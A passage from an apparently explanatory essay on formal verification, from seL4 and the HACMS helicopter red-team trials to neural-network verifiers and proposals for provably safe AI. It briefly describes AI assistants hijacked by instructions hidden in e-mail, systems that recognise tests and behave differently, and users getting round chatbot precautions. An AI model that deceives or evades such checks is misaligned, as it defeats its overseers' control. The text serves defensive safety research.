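2. The driver can therefore use at most 500 × 3 microseconds = 1.5 milliseconds.
3. This leaves 3.5 milliseconds for the control loop, which needs 3.

The control loop meets its deadline even if the driver is malicious, as long as switching between the two takes less than the remaining half millisecond. However, the integrity proof for the real-time version isn't finished yet. The camera could also bypass the policy through direct memory access, unless the designer adds hardware that restricts which memory each device can reach.

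### When the camera may send messages

A camera that cannot influence the flight is of little use for navigation, so the designer adds a channel between the camera program and the controller. The camera program may send its estimate of the height above the ground on this channel, and the controller may receive it. This adds two triples to the policy, (camera, Send, channel) and (controller, Receive, channel).

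The camera program still can't write to the motors. But suppose the helicopter is 10 metres above the ground and the controller has orders to fly at 30:

1. The attacker's code sends the message "80 metres". The kernel delivers it, as the policy allows.
2. The controller concludes that it is 50 metres too high and reduces power. It has authority over the motors, so the policy allows this too.
3. The helicopter hits the ground.

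Integrity held throughout, because it limits what each component may change but doesn't guarantee that a permitted message is true. The helicopter's safety now depends on what the controller does with the message.

The controller could compare the camera's estimate with a separate height sensor. Suppose the sensor is always accurate to within 2 metres, and the controller ignores any estimate more than 5 metres from the sensor's reading. An estimate that passes this check is wrong by at most 7 metres. Except when landing, if the controller keeps the estimated height at 10 metres or more, the helicopter's real height is at least 3 metres, whatever the camera program sends. This guarantee depends on a proof about the controller's code and on the assumption that the sensor is that accurate. seL4 prevents the attacker from altering the check, the sensor's readings or the command that follows.

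Besides sending false estimates, the attacker can stop the controller by sending nothing, if the controller waits for each message without a time limit. A malformed message could trigger a buffer overflow in the controller and let the attacker run code there, with authority over the motors. If the two programs exchange data through shared memory, the camera program could change a number after the controller has checked it but before the controller uses it. So the designer has a good deal more to prove, even when the channel is narrow.

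### The unmanned helicopter

The American defence research agency DARPA tested this kind of design on real aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme, HACMS. Klein and colleagues describe the work in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018). The largest aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Its flight computer controls the flying, and its mission computer communicates with the ground station and navigates by camera.

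In 2013 a red team, professional penetration testers hired by DARPA, attacked the original version. They gained enough control to crash the helicopter or send it anywhere they liked. The mission computer's software was then a single large application on Linux. Boeing's engineers reorganised it in stages:

1. They put all of it, including Linux, into a virtual machine on top of seL4. This made nothing more secure, but it allowed them to take the software apart.
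2. They split it between two virtual machines, one for communication with the ground station and one for the camera, and moved access to the network into a separate component.
3. They rewrote the communication, the cryptography and the mission manager, which receives the camera's data, to run directly on seL4. Only the camera and WiFi software stayed on Linux.

The engineers expected attackers to break into Linux eventually. An attacker who did so could send false data to the mission manager, which checked it, but could not reach anything else. An attacker who took over the network component could alter or insert messages, but encryption and authentication would prevent false commands from reaching the flight computer.

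The helicopter first flew with seL4 in July 2015, according to *SMACCM*, Trustworthy Systems' history of the project. The red team received all the code and documentation for the new version, access to its external communications, and full administrator rights on the camera's virtual machine. They could do what they liked inside that machine but failed to break out of it. In February 2017 the helicopter flew a mission in Arizona under attack from hostile camera software and from a virus on a USB stick inserted during maintenance. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the safety pilot on board never had to touch the controls.

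This was a demanding test of isolation because the testers were given administrator rights and didn't have to spend time breaking into Linux first. But Klein and colleagues concede that the result "does not prove security", as with any test that finds nothing. The improvement since 2013 can't be credited to seL4's proof alone, because the engineers had added authentication and rewritten critical components in Ivory, a language that prevents memory errors. Cofer (2018) also lists a verified model of the architecture among the main elements of the method. An unverified microkernel might have withstood the same attacks, but the proof adds a reason to expect isolation to hold against attacks the testers didn't think of.

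The security argument for the whole helicopter also had gaps. Ivory prevents a program from crashing but does not ensure that it does what it should, so nobody had proved that the mission manager's checks on the camera data were adequate. The link between the proofs and the overall security analysis was informal.

Even the policy needs checking. A design diagram for such a system has a few boxes and arrows, but the running system contains tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and a single wrong capability could open a path that the diagram doesn't show. The project's tools used the diagram to generate the capabilities and a proof that they allow only the connections it shows. The team also proved that a detailed model of the start-up program distributes the capabilities correctly, but did not prove this for the program's code. In early 2025, Heiser reported that the corresponding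 proofs for a newer set of tools were incomplete and based on an older version.

### Critical flaws in Linux

HACMS concerned a few aircraft with few functions. Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018) asked in *The Jury Is In* how much isolation would help a general-purpose operating system. They examined all 115 Linux kernel flaws that a public database rated critical in late 2017, and judged what each would do in a hypothetical system that had all of Linux's functions but was built from separate components on seL4.

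The answer depends on what the attacker wants to harm. Biggs and colleagues imagined a bug-free application that handles something sensitive and needs the network, file storage and the screen. For each flaw they assumed the worst that its description allowed. Two of them rated every flaw independently, and the third decided where they disagreed. Three descriptions were too vague to rate, which left 112:

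| Effect on the application in the new system | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None, even if the microkernel is unverified | 33 | 29% |
| None, but only because the microkernel is verified | 12 | 11% |
| The attacker can deny it a service, such as the network | 19 | 17% |
| The attacker can still read or change some of its data | 43 | 38% |
| As bad as in Linux | 5 | 4% |

One flaw that isolation alone would make harmless was in a driver for wireless USB devices. A specially made network packet could make the driver copy far too much data and overwrite memory. In Linux the driver is part of the kernel, so the attacker might take over the whole machine. In the new system, they would control a driver that can do little besides exchange data with the WiFi component. Another flaw, in how Linux managed memory pages on some Nexus devices, let an application gain the kernel's privileges. A microkernel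 also has to manage pages and could contain the same mistake, but the proof would have exposed it. A flaw in a touchscreen driver was among the five that would remain critical. The driver needs access to a connection that it shares with other chips, and an attacker could use that connection to replace the software that starts the phone before any kernel is running.

Biggs and colleagues conclude that 96% of the flaws would no longer be critical. That includes 43 flaws, the largest group in the table, that would still let an attacker read or change the application's data. They count these as less than critical because the attacker would no longer control the whole system. Dividing the system into isolated components appears to help more than proving the kernel correct, since isolation alone eliminates 33 flaws and verification another 12. But a flaw in the kernel can break that isolation,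 and Heiser notes that researchers have found critical flaws in three commercial microkernels.

The authors had an interest in this result. Heiser leads the development of seL4 and carried out the study with two undergraduate students. In a blog post about it, he writes that he had spent about a quarter of a century improving microkernels and getting them into use. Many of the ratings required judgement, and nobody outside the group checked them as part of the study. But the paper describes its method and lists the rating for every flaw, so others can repeat the work.

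Some of the study's assumptions favour the microkernel. It assumes that the application encrypts its files and network traffic so that it needn't trust the components that handle them, but few existing applications do this fully. The study also counts the flaws that the new system would avoid but not those it might introduce, and unverified versions of seL4 have had critical flaws. But the study understates the benefit for the many applications that don't need a trustworthy screen.

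Biggs and colleagues put the statistical uncertainty at about nine percentage points. That would be roughly right if the 112 flaws were unrelated, but many probably were related. For example, nine flaws with consecutive database numbers all received the same rating. The real uncertainty is therefore larger, but it would have to be very large to overturn the finding that isolation limits the damage from most such flaws.

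### Why seL4 and CompCert don't fit together

The seL4 group tried compiling its verified kernel with CompCert, which is also verified, but did not adopt the compiler. One reason was that the kernel became slower, according to the forum discussion *Compiling seL4 with CompCert*. The other was Heiser's concern that the two projects might not define C in the same way.

To conclude that the compiled kernel meets its specification, someone would have to prove that the kernel has no undefined behaviour in CompCert's model, and that it also has every behaviour from that model in Isabelle's model. Neither project's theorem proves this.

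The models differ in ways that matter to a kernel. Isabelle's model treats memory as a long row of numbered bytes, as the hardware does. CompCert's treats it as separate blocks, roughly one for each variable, and a pointer as a block plus a position within it. To save space, seL4 packs an object's address and other data into a few machine words, then extracts the address by shifting and masking bits. The result is an address in Isabelle's model, but in CompCert's the same operations on a pointer can give an undefined value. The theorem would then no longer cover the kernel, though the compiled code may well work.

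The two proof assistants use different logics, so somebody would also have to translate one of the models and its theorems into the other system, then either prove the translation correct or add it to the trusted computing base.

Translation validation of GCC's output avoids the problem. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proving compilation correctness*, it worked for every function covered by the kernel's proof at GCC's first optimisation level, and for many at the second. It even protects against a back door deliberately hidden in the compiler, because the check doesn't depend on how the compiler produced the code.

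CompCert can still be useful for programs that run on seL4, as Heiser wrote in *Joint a formally verified C compiler with seL4?*, a 2015 mailing-list discussion. CompCert's theorem assumes that no other program changes the compiled program's memory while it runs, and seL4's integrity theorem can guarantee this. People still have to check informally that each theorem provides what the other assumes.

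## What can be proved about an AI system

seL4's integrity theorem makes no assumption about the code it confines, so the helicopter's camera program could just as well contain a neural network. A neural network is a long calculation whose constants, called parameters or weights, come from training on examples instead of from a programmer. Nobody chose the individual numbers for a reason, so there is no design to compare them with.

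A proof about an AI system can concern the ordinary software around the network, the trained network itself, or a single output. These are possible theorems about a language model that writes and runs code for a company:

| Target | A possible theorem | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Software around the model | The model's programs cannot change the payroll database | Whether they do the right thing with the files they may change |
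| Trained network | Slightly changing an input never changes the answer | Whether the answer was right to begin with |
| Output | This sorting program returns its input in order | Whether the next program will be correct |

### The software around the model

A verified kernel can keep a model's programs away from memory and devices, but it doesn't identify many of the actions that matter, such as payments and e-mails. An AI agent performs these actions by calling tools, so developers put a permission check between the agent and its tools. *Tether* (2026) presents a verified engine for such checks. The engine is stateful, meaning its decisions can depend on what the agent did earlier. For example, a rule could let an agent send e-mail only until it has read a confidential file.

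*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) leaves the work of justifying an action to the agent. Each call to a tool has to come with a proof that the call preserves a contract, and a checker called the Airlock tests the proof before the call goes through. Suppose the contract is that an account must always hold at least 1,000 euros, and it now holds 1,500:

1. The agent asks to pay 400 euros and attaches a proof that 1,500 − 400 = 1,100, which is at least 1,000. The checker accepts it.
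2. The agent asks to pay another 200 euros. This would leave 900, so no valid proof exists, and the checker refuses the payment whatever reasons the agent gives.

The contract is an invariant, like those in seL4. It doesn't matter how the agent finds a proof, just as it doesn't matter how CompCert's unproved register allocator finds its solution. If the agent finds no proof, it may not finish its task, but the contract still holds under the stated assumptions. In the example, these would include that the checker has the correct current balance and that the payment tool deducts exactly the amount requested.

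Rules about an agent's files and network connections must also be put in a form the operating system can enforce. *ClawLess* (2026) translates a formal model of permissions into rules about system calls, the requests that programs make to a kernel. This translation is easy to get wrong. For example, the Linux call `sendfile` copies data directly from one file to another file or to a network connection, so it needs permission to read the source and write to the destination. If the translator treated it as an ordinary read, an agent could send out any file it could read. ClawLess also runs agent-written scripts in a separate sandbox, with only some of the agent's permissions.

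These checks are only as good as the policy they enforce. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that policies for operating systems and browsers usually refer to a fixed list of actions. An agent instead turns a vague request, such as "organise my trip", directly into low-level tool calls, with no layer in between where it would be natural to state what the user meant. The paper treats reliably translating such requests into formal policies as an unsolved problem.

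A machine can also be configured in a way that does not match a correct policy. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misconfiguration that left test machines connected to the internet. A kernel proof does not rule out this kind of fault, because a correct kernel also enforces a mistaken configuration.

Other proofs concern the code that runs the model. A customer who pays for answers from a particular model can't easily tell whether the provider used a cheaper one. *NanoZK* (2026) addresses this with zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its secret parts, here the model's weights. The provider supplies a proof for each layer of the network. For a network with the 12 layers and the width of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, *NanoZK* projects that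 checking the proofs would take about six minutes on one processor thread, or half a minute on 12. The proofs show that the answer came from the stated network, but not that the answer is correct.

### Robustness around one input

The property of trained networks that researchers verify most often is local robustness, which means that small changes to a particular input do not change the network's answer. For a network f, an input x and a small number ε, the definition is:

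> For every input x′ in which each number differs from the corresponding number in x by at most ε, f gives x′ the same class as x.

If x is a photograph and ε is one step of brightness, the theorem covers every picture that can be made by brightening or darkening each pixel by up to one step, which is far too many to test. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives a more general form, in which a verifier must show that no input from a given set leads to an output in a given unsafe set. This problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast for every network. Verifiers for large networks are therefore usually sound but incomplete, meaning that if they work correctly, they never confirm a false property but may fail to confirm a true one.

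The simplest method follows ranges of numbers through the network. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and one output, y:

> h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
>
> h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
>
> y = h₁ − 2·h₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves others unchanged. Suppose the network's answer is "yes" if y is greater than 1.5. For x₁ = x₂ = 1, y is 2 and the answer is "yes". To show that it stays "yes" when each input changes by up to 0.1, let both inputs range from 0.9 to 1.1:

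1. x₁ + x₂ lies between 1.8 and 2.2, and so does h₁.
2. x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.2.
3. y is therefore at least 1.8 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.4.

This doesn't settle the question, because 1.4 is less than 1.5. But the property is true. If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and y = 3x₂ − x₁, which is smallest at 3 × 0.9 − 1.1 = 1.6. If x₁ is less than x₂, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 1.8. So the true minimum is 1.6.

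The interval bound is too low because it combines two worst cases that can't occur together. h₁ is 1.8 only if both inputs are 0.9, but h₂ is 0.2 only if x₁ is 1.1.

This looseness grows with depth, because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide. Suppose two values, a and b, each have a range of width w, and all values stay positive, so that ReLU changes nothing. One layer calculates a + b and a − b, and the method correctly gives each a range of width 2w. The next layer adds these two results, and the method gives the sum a width of 4w. But (a + b) + (a − b) is 2a, whose true width is 2w. After two layers, the range is twice as wide as it should be. If the pattern repeats, after 20 layers it is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as wide as it should be. Real networks are less regular, but they lose precision in the same way.

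Better methods track where the uncertainty came from. One way is to use a zonotope, which represents the inputs of the example as x₁ = 1 + 0.1e₁ and x₂ = 1 + 0.1e₂, with e₁ and e₂ each between −1 and 1. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) gives the general definition. The sum is then 2 + 0.1e₁ + 0.1e₂ and the difference is 0.1e₁ − 0.1e₂. Adding the two gives 2 + 0.2e₁, which has the right width because the e₂ terms cancel.

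Precision is then lost only at a ReLU whose input may be positive or negative. One remedy is to bound the ReLU by a straight line. If z lies between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(z) is at most 0.5z + 0.1. Since h₁ is simply x₁ + x₂ here, this gives:

> y ≥ x₁ + x₂ − 2 × (0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1) = 2x₂ − 0.2 ≥ 1.6

In this example the line happens to give the exact minimum. In a large network, thousands of such lines each add some error, and the verifier may be unable to decide whether the property holds. It can then treat the positive and negative cases of a ReLU separately, as in the calculation of the true minimum above. Each split can double the number of cases, so 30 undecided ReLUs can produce about a billion cases. The best current verifiers combine linear bounds with splitting and run on graphics processors.

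### What verifiers achieved in 2026

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 tools that competed on the same problems. A tool earned 10 points for proving a property or finding a counterexample, and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. These are some of its results:

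| Network | Parameters | Property | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision warnings for aircraft | 13,000 | The advice meets a rule for a given range of positions and speeds | 186 of 186 |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | Paraphrases of a sentence get the same class | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Settings for a power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | Predicted settings do not exceed limits by more than a tolerance | 68 of 69 |
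| Image recognition, small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Local robustness | 123 of 200 |
| Image recognition, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Local robustness | 160 of 200 |
| Image recognition, VGG-16 | 138 million | Robustness to changes in between one and all 150,528 pixel values | 18 of 18 |

The success rates do not measure how often verification works on typical inputs. For some of the image networks, a benchmark's organisers had removed the problems that a basic method could solve, so an unfiltered selection would have been easier. On the other hand, the transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) were built to be verifiable. They had only two or three layers and classified about 60% of pictures correctly.

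Verification of small networks has clearly improved. When researchers first verified the aircraft networks, checking a single property took between seconds and days, and some attempts never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

Designers can train larger networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Konstantin Kaulen trained image classifiers this way for one of the benchmarks. When each pixel value could change by 2/255 of the full range, the more verifiable of two networks classified 84% of pictures correctly and was also provably robust on 66%. With changes of 8/255, a network of the same design was correct on 57% and provably robust on 35%. Even on these and similar networks, α,β-CROWN failed to solve 5% of 60,000 problems within 1,000 seconds each.

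The sentence classifiers come closest to the concerns people have about chatbots. One is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The researchers took the smallest box that contains the numbers for a sentence and its paraphrases, and checked whether the classifier gives every point in it the same answer. It did in only 418 of the 1,080 cases. The counterexamples may overstate the problem, because a point in the box need not correspond to a real sentence. The proofs don't cover paraphrases that fall outside the box, or the language model that produces the numbers.

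The verifiers themselves have not been proved correct, and they contain bugs. The organisers scored at least one answer as wrong from eight of the 13 tools, including one from α,β-CROWN. Most of the errors came from one tool that wrote its counterexamples incorrectly. A false claim of proof is harder to detect, because somebody has to find a counterexample. On the small transformers, a tool called ACT reported proving all 200 properties, 77 more than the winner. This could be a real advance, but ACT gave 10 wrong answers on other benchmarks, and the designers of this one had removed most cases with counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to supply a proof that a separate program can check.

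The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had no answers scored as wrong. Two people developed it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, and it did nearly as well as a verifier built on years of research.

Rounding can also undermine a proof. Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round after each operation. The result can depend on the order of the operations and on the software version, so a network's output may cross a boundary that the proof rules out. The organisers judged the counterexamples with one fixed software version, which made the competition fair but did not solve the problem for networks that run elsewhere.

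### Why language models are harder

Language models are hard to verify partly because of their size, but also because text has no obvious equivalent of a small change to a picture. Changing a picture by one brightness step clearly should not matter, whereas adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a page.

A theorem about all texts avoids this problem but covers too many texts to test one by one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, texts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that in the worst case, a verifier that can only run the model has to test every one. The paper therefore proposes restricting proofs to sets of texts with a structure that a verifier can use, such as those that follow a simple grammar.

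Another approach is to limit how much any layer can amplify a change in its input. If each of 12 layers can at most double a change, the whole network can amplify it at most 2¹² = 4,096 times. This bound is valid but usually far too high to be useful. Tightening the limit for each layer would lower the bound, but the model would perform worse because a transformer's attention layers must distinguish sharply between relevant and irrelevant words.

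*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies such methods to parts of real language models. It proves bounds on attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and in an early layer of a larger version. The bounds hold for small changes in the numbers that represent a text. They show how a finding about one input can extend to similar inputs, but they don't restrict the model's final output. Each experiment used three to five texts.

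Even a complete proof of robustness would leave open the most important question, whether the network's answers are right. A network that gives the same answer to every input is perfectly robust but useless, like the compiler that rejects every program. Proving that answers are right requires a formal definition of the right answer, and people train neural networks largely for tasks where nobody can write one down.

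### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

The right answer is easy to define for some toy tasks, such as finding the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on this task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, they proved lower bounds on the networks' accuracy across all possible inputs, rather than only around a few chosen ones.

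Each proof has two parts. The first is a program C that calculates a number from a network's weights, and an argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, for any network of this design. The second is a run of C on the actual weights. If C returns 0.95, the network is right on at least 95% of inputs.

The crudest version of C tries all 64⁴, or about 17 million, inputs. To find shorter calculations, the researchers used mechanistic interpretability, which means working out a network's procedure from its weights. These networks have a single attention layer, which forms a weighted average of information about the four numbers. They found that a number receives about 3.4 times as much weight as a number smaller by one, and that the layer copies to the output whichever number receives the most weight. For 5, 9, 20 and 3, nearly all the weight falls on 20. In a difficult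 case such as 19, 19, 20 and 19, the 20 receives about 3.4 / (3.4 + 3) = 53% of the weight.

The explanation made much shorter proofs possible, but with weaker bounds:

| Proof | Operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the separate paths through the network | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the rule that larger numbers get more weight | 2 million | 70.2% |

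The averages are over 151 networks, which the researchers trained from different random starting points. Their true accuracy was also 99.9%.

The 34-million-operation proof uses the fact that attention takes an average. If the input is 5, 9, 20, 3, the 5 or the 9 might push the network's output towards a wrong answer instead of 20. But a mixture of 5 and 9 can't push the output further towards a wrong answer than the worse of the two would alone. So the proof only has to cover inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. It also assumes the least favourable order of the numbers, which avoids checking every order separately.

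This saving grows with the length of the input. For ten numbers, trying every input would mean checking about 10¹⁸ cases, while the computation the shorter proof needs grows only with the square of the input's length.

The shortest proofs, like the interval calculation, lose accuracy because they combine the worst case for one part of the network with the worst case for another, even when no single input produces both. Gross and colleagues reduced this loss by first separating what varies a lot from what hardly varies. Without this step, the proof in the last row of the table would guarantee only 34.9%.

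Errors also accumulate when a proof simplifies several parts at once. The attention weights come from multiplying several matrices, and their product is very close to a simple pattern. When the researchers simplified each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the small errors combined, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the resulting guarantee worthless. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors mostly cancel, and suggest that researchers may have to accept estimates of typical behaviour instead of guarantees.

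The quality of a bound is still informative. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method as a way to judge explanations of networks, because a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound or a shorter calculation. Gross and colleagues found some support for this. Among proofs that assumed the same simple attention pattern, guarantees were better for networks closer to that pattern.

Later studies extended the method to small transformers that perform modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, and related algebraic operations. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle to applying the method to larger models is that researchers have written these proofs by hand. It proposes using a crosscoder, a second network that describes the first one's internal values in terms of simpler features. A general procedure for turning a crosscoder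 into a proof would work for any model that has a crosscoder. That procedure doesn't exist yet, and part of the attention mechanism still lacks a suitable explanation.

For now, compact proofs guarantee the average accuracy of very small networks on tasks with a known right answer. They do not identify which inputs the network gets wrong, so a network with a guaranteed accuracy of 95% could still fail on the inputs that matter most to a user.

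### Checking the output instead

An answer can sometimes be proved correct without any knowledge of the network that produced it. If a model outputs 83 × 97 as a factorization of 8,051, anyone can confirm it by multiplying.

Generated programs can come with proofs, just as compilers and kernels can have proofs written by AI. *ConVer* (2026) uses language models to help the automatic verifier ESBMC with programs it can't handle alone. A model proposes a contract for each function (a precondition and a postcondition) and invariants for the loops, and ESBMC then tests them. Contracts keep the problem small because ESBMC can check a call without analyzing the called function's code each time.

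ESBMC alone reached a result on 42% of 24 difficult programs, and on 62% when given contracts from the best of three models. The models enabled it to verify six or seven of another 11 programs with recursion or loops. All three models failed on the same four programs because these needed complicated invariants connecting several functions. None of the three was among the strongest models of 2026, so these figures probably understate what current models can do.

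A checked proof shows that one version of a program meets its specification, so a new version needs a new check. If the model fails to find a proof, the user gets nothing or has to decide whether to trust an unproved program. Many useful outputs, such as a meeting summary or advice to a patient, have no specification that a program could check.

The proof doesn't show that running the program is a good idea, either. A program that encrypts every file on a disk can be proved to do so whether the owner wants to protect the data or a criminal wants a ransom. And if the specification leaves choices open, the program could use them to reveal a secret, like the scheduler in the seL4 example.

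## Whether alignment could rest on small verified parts

A proof about one output of a model leaves the next output unproved. A small verified part that stays in place whatever the model does would be more useful, and seL4 is such a part for the programs that run on it. The same approach would work for an AI system if four premises held:

1. People can state precisely the property they want.
2. A small part of the system controls whether the property holds.
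3. People can prove that this part works.
4. The unverified rest of the system cannot defeat it.

If all four hold for some property, the system has that property, and nobody needs to understand the neural network inside it. They hold for the integrity of seL4, as long as the hardware behaves as the proof assumes. In an AI system, a spending limit can meet all four, but alignment itself fails the first because nobody can yet write down in logic what it means to pursue what a user intends.

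### Two proposals for guaranteed safety

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes running powerful AI only as proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. AI would discover the methods, write the code and find the proofs. People would write the specifications with AI's help, but AI would not be allowed to write the program that checks the proofs. That program can be very small, and one for the proof language Metamath has about 300 lines. No AI system, however intelligent, can prove something false, so the check works even if a hostile system wrote the proof.

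They would extend such checks to physical devices. Suppose terrorists want to use AI to design a virus, have a laboratory make its DNA, and spread it with drones. Under the proposal, without a proof of safety, the software would not release the design, the DNA synthesis machine would not run, and the drones would not take off.

Tegmark and Omohundro call this the only path to guaranteed control of AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. They rely on Kurt Gödel's theorem that every statement that follows from a set of axioms has a proof. They argue that if a computer's safety has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a capable AI may find. This is right for a computer that matches its formal description exactly. But the theorem guarantees only that a proof exists, so a system can be safe even if nobody has found the proof or could ever finish writing it down.

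Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a broader family of methods. The 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro. Every method in the family has three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier shows that the system, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model.

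In seL4, the formal model of C and the processor corresponds to the world model, the integrity property to the specification, and Isabelle to the verifier.

The guarantee can also be an upper limit on the probability of harm. Suppose a proof covers 1,000 decisions, and the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each one. The system then stays safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 99% if ε is 1 in 100,000 but only 37% if ε is 1 in 1,000. For this calculation to be valid, ε must apply to the actions the AI system actually chooses. If the system tends to choose actions that the model is wrong about, an error rate measured on ordinary actions will be too low.

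Dalrymple and colleagues think testing alone can't provide this much assurance. ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for months, but users got round its precautions within a day of its release. A more capable system might also recognise a test and behave differently. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later reduced the rate to under 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports theory more than proof, because engineers calculate the loads on a bridge and add a safety margin without proving that it will stand.

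### An assistant that makes payments

Suppose a household lets an AI assistant pay its bills. Nobody has proved anything about the assistant, but it can't pay anyone directly. It sends requests to a small program, the gate, which alone holds the bank password. The gate has a list R of approved recipients, a daily limit L of 20,000 cents (200 euros), and a record s of what it has spent today. It pays an amount a to a recipient r only if:

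> r is in R, a > 0, and a ≤ L − s

It then adds a to s. The invariant is that s lies between 0 and L, and that all of today's payments went to recipients in R. The proof is short:

1. At midnight the gate sets s to 0. It has made no payments yet that day, so the invariant holds.
2. If the gate refuses a request, nothing changes.
3. If it pays, r is in R. Since a is positive and at most L − s, the new total s + a still lies between 0 and L.

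A small mistake in the conditions could let the assistant overspend. Without the condition a > 0, the assistant could request a payment of −50,000 cents. The gate would reduce s to −50,000, and the assistant could then spend 700 euros that day. If the programmer had written the last condition as s + a ≤ L, a huge value of a could make the sum overflow and turn negative, as in the binary search. Trying to prove the gate correct would expose both mistakes.

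Like seL4's integrity theorem, the proof holds whether the assistant is confused, deceptive or controlled by someone who hid instructions in an e-mail. In 30 days the household can lose at most 6,000 euros, and only to recipients on its list.

What the household really wants is for each payment to serve its interests. If the assistant pays a plumber 150 euros, that depends on whether the plumber fixed the pipe, whether the price was fair, and whether the family needed the money for something more urgent. The gate has no access to any of these facts, and the family might not agree about the last one. A programmer could add rules that come closer to what the household wants:

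| Rule | What a proof could show | A bad payment that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| The payment matches an invoice | The amount and recipient are the same as on the invoice | The invoice is for work that nobody did |
| The user approves the payment | The user pressed the button | The assistant described the payment misleadingly |
| A trained classifier rates the payment as useful | The rating was high enough | The classifier was wrong |

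All three rules would probably prevent some bad payments. But Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure that tracks harm well in ordinary situations may stop doing so once a system optimises for it. They rank specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. The limit and the list are at level 3, which covers hand-written rules about limited properties. The rule with the classifier is at level 4, which covers logical rules that rely on a neural network to recognise a human concept. Level 7 is a specification of everything that people might want, in every context.

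The gate also can't make the assistant do anything useful. If the assistant never pays the rent, the invariant still holds, but the family may be evicted. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a trustworthy backup system for cases where stopping is itself dangerous. Here, a verified standing order could pay the rent on the 28th from money set aside for it if the assistant hasn't already done so, but someone has to anticipate each such case.

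### Stating the property

In *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, Muehlhauser gives an example from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that breaking his encryption system was as hard as factoring a large number. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break it much more easily by tricking a user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choice. The proof was correct, but the security requirement left out this kind of attack. Muehlhauser expects requirements for a "friendly" AI, one that is good for people, to be harder to write than security requirements, because they involve difficult philosophical questions.

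He still thinks proof is necessary, and gives MIRI's view that such an AI might work if people prove it correct and definitely won't if they don't. The claim that software won't work without a proof is too strong as a general rule, since most reliable software has none. The argument for it here is that a highly capable AI might look for the remaining mistakes.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) focuses on the physical world and argues that proving a new DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. In 2022, researchers could simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Proving that content won't misinform people may be even harder. A genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context, so the simulation would have to include its future viewers.

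A commenter on the essay objects that Dickson attacks an exaggerated version of the proposals. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a machine that provably can't make certain pathogens, which would require a list of forbidden sequences but no simulation of bodies. But they also propose an AI system that would verify, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a limit, and Dickson's objection applies to that proposal. The two proposals differ in the same way as those in the payment example, since a list of forbidden sequences can be checked exactly but doesn't include a pathogen that nobody has thought of.

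Dickson is less fair when he says that supporters of these methods mostly expect to guarantee failure rates of zero, because Dalrymple and colleagues' definition explicitly allows limits on the probability of failure.

Proponents of safety proofs have several replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that an AI system can be very dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. However, a plan needs accurate predictions only about the steps it takes, while a safety proof has to cover everything the system is permitted to do. The AI's own model might also be encoded in a neural network in a form that nobody can read.

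Their advice to specify the whole system rather than its components is more convincing. Nobody can formally define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but engineers can define what it means for a car to hit something. They also suggest treating people as unpredictable, so that the proof covers every way a person might behave. The payment gate does this, because its limit holds whatever the household does with its requests. A guarantee that the household will be satisfied can't do this, since it depends on what people think and do.

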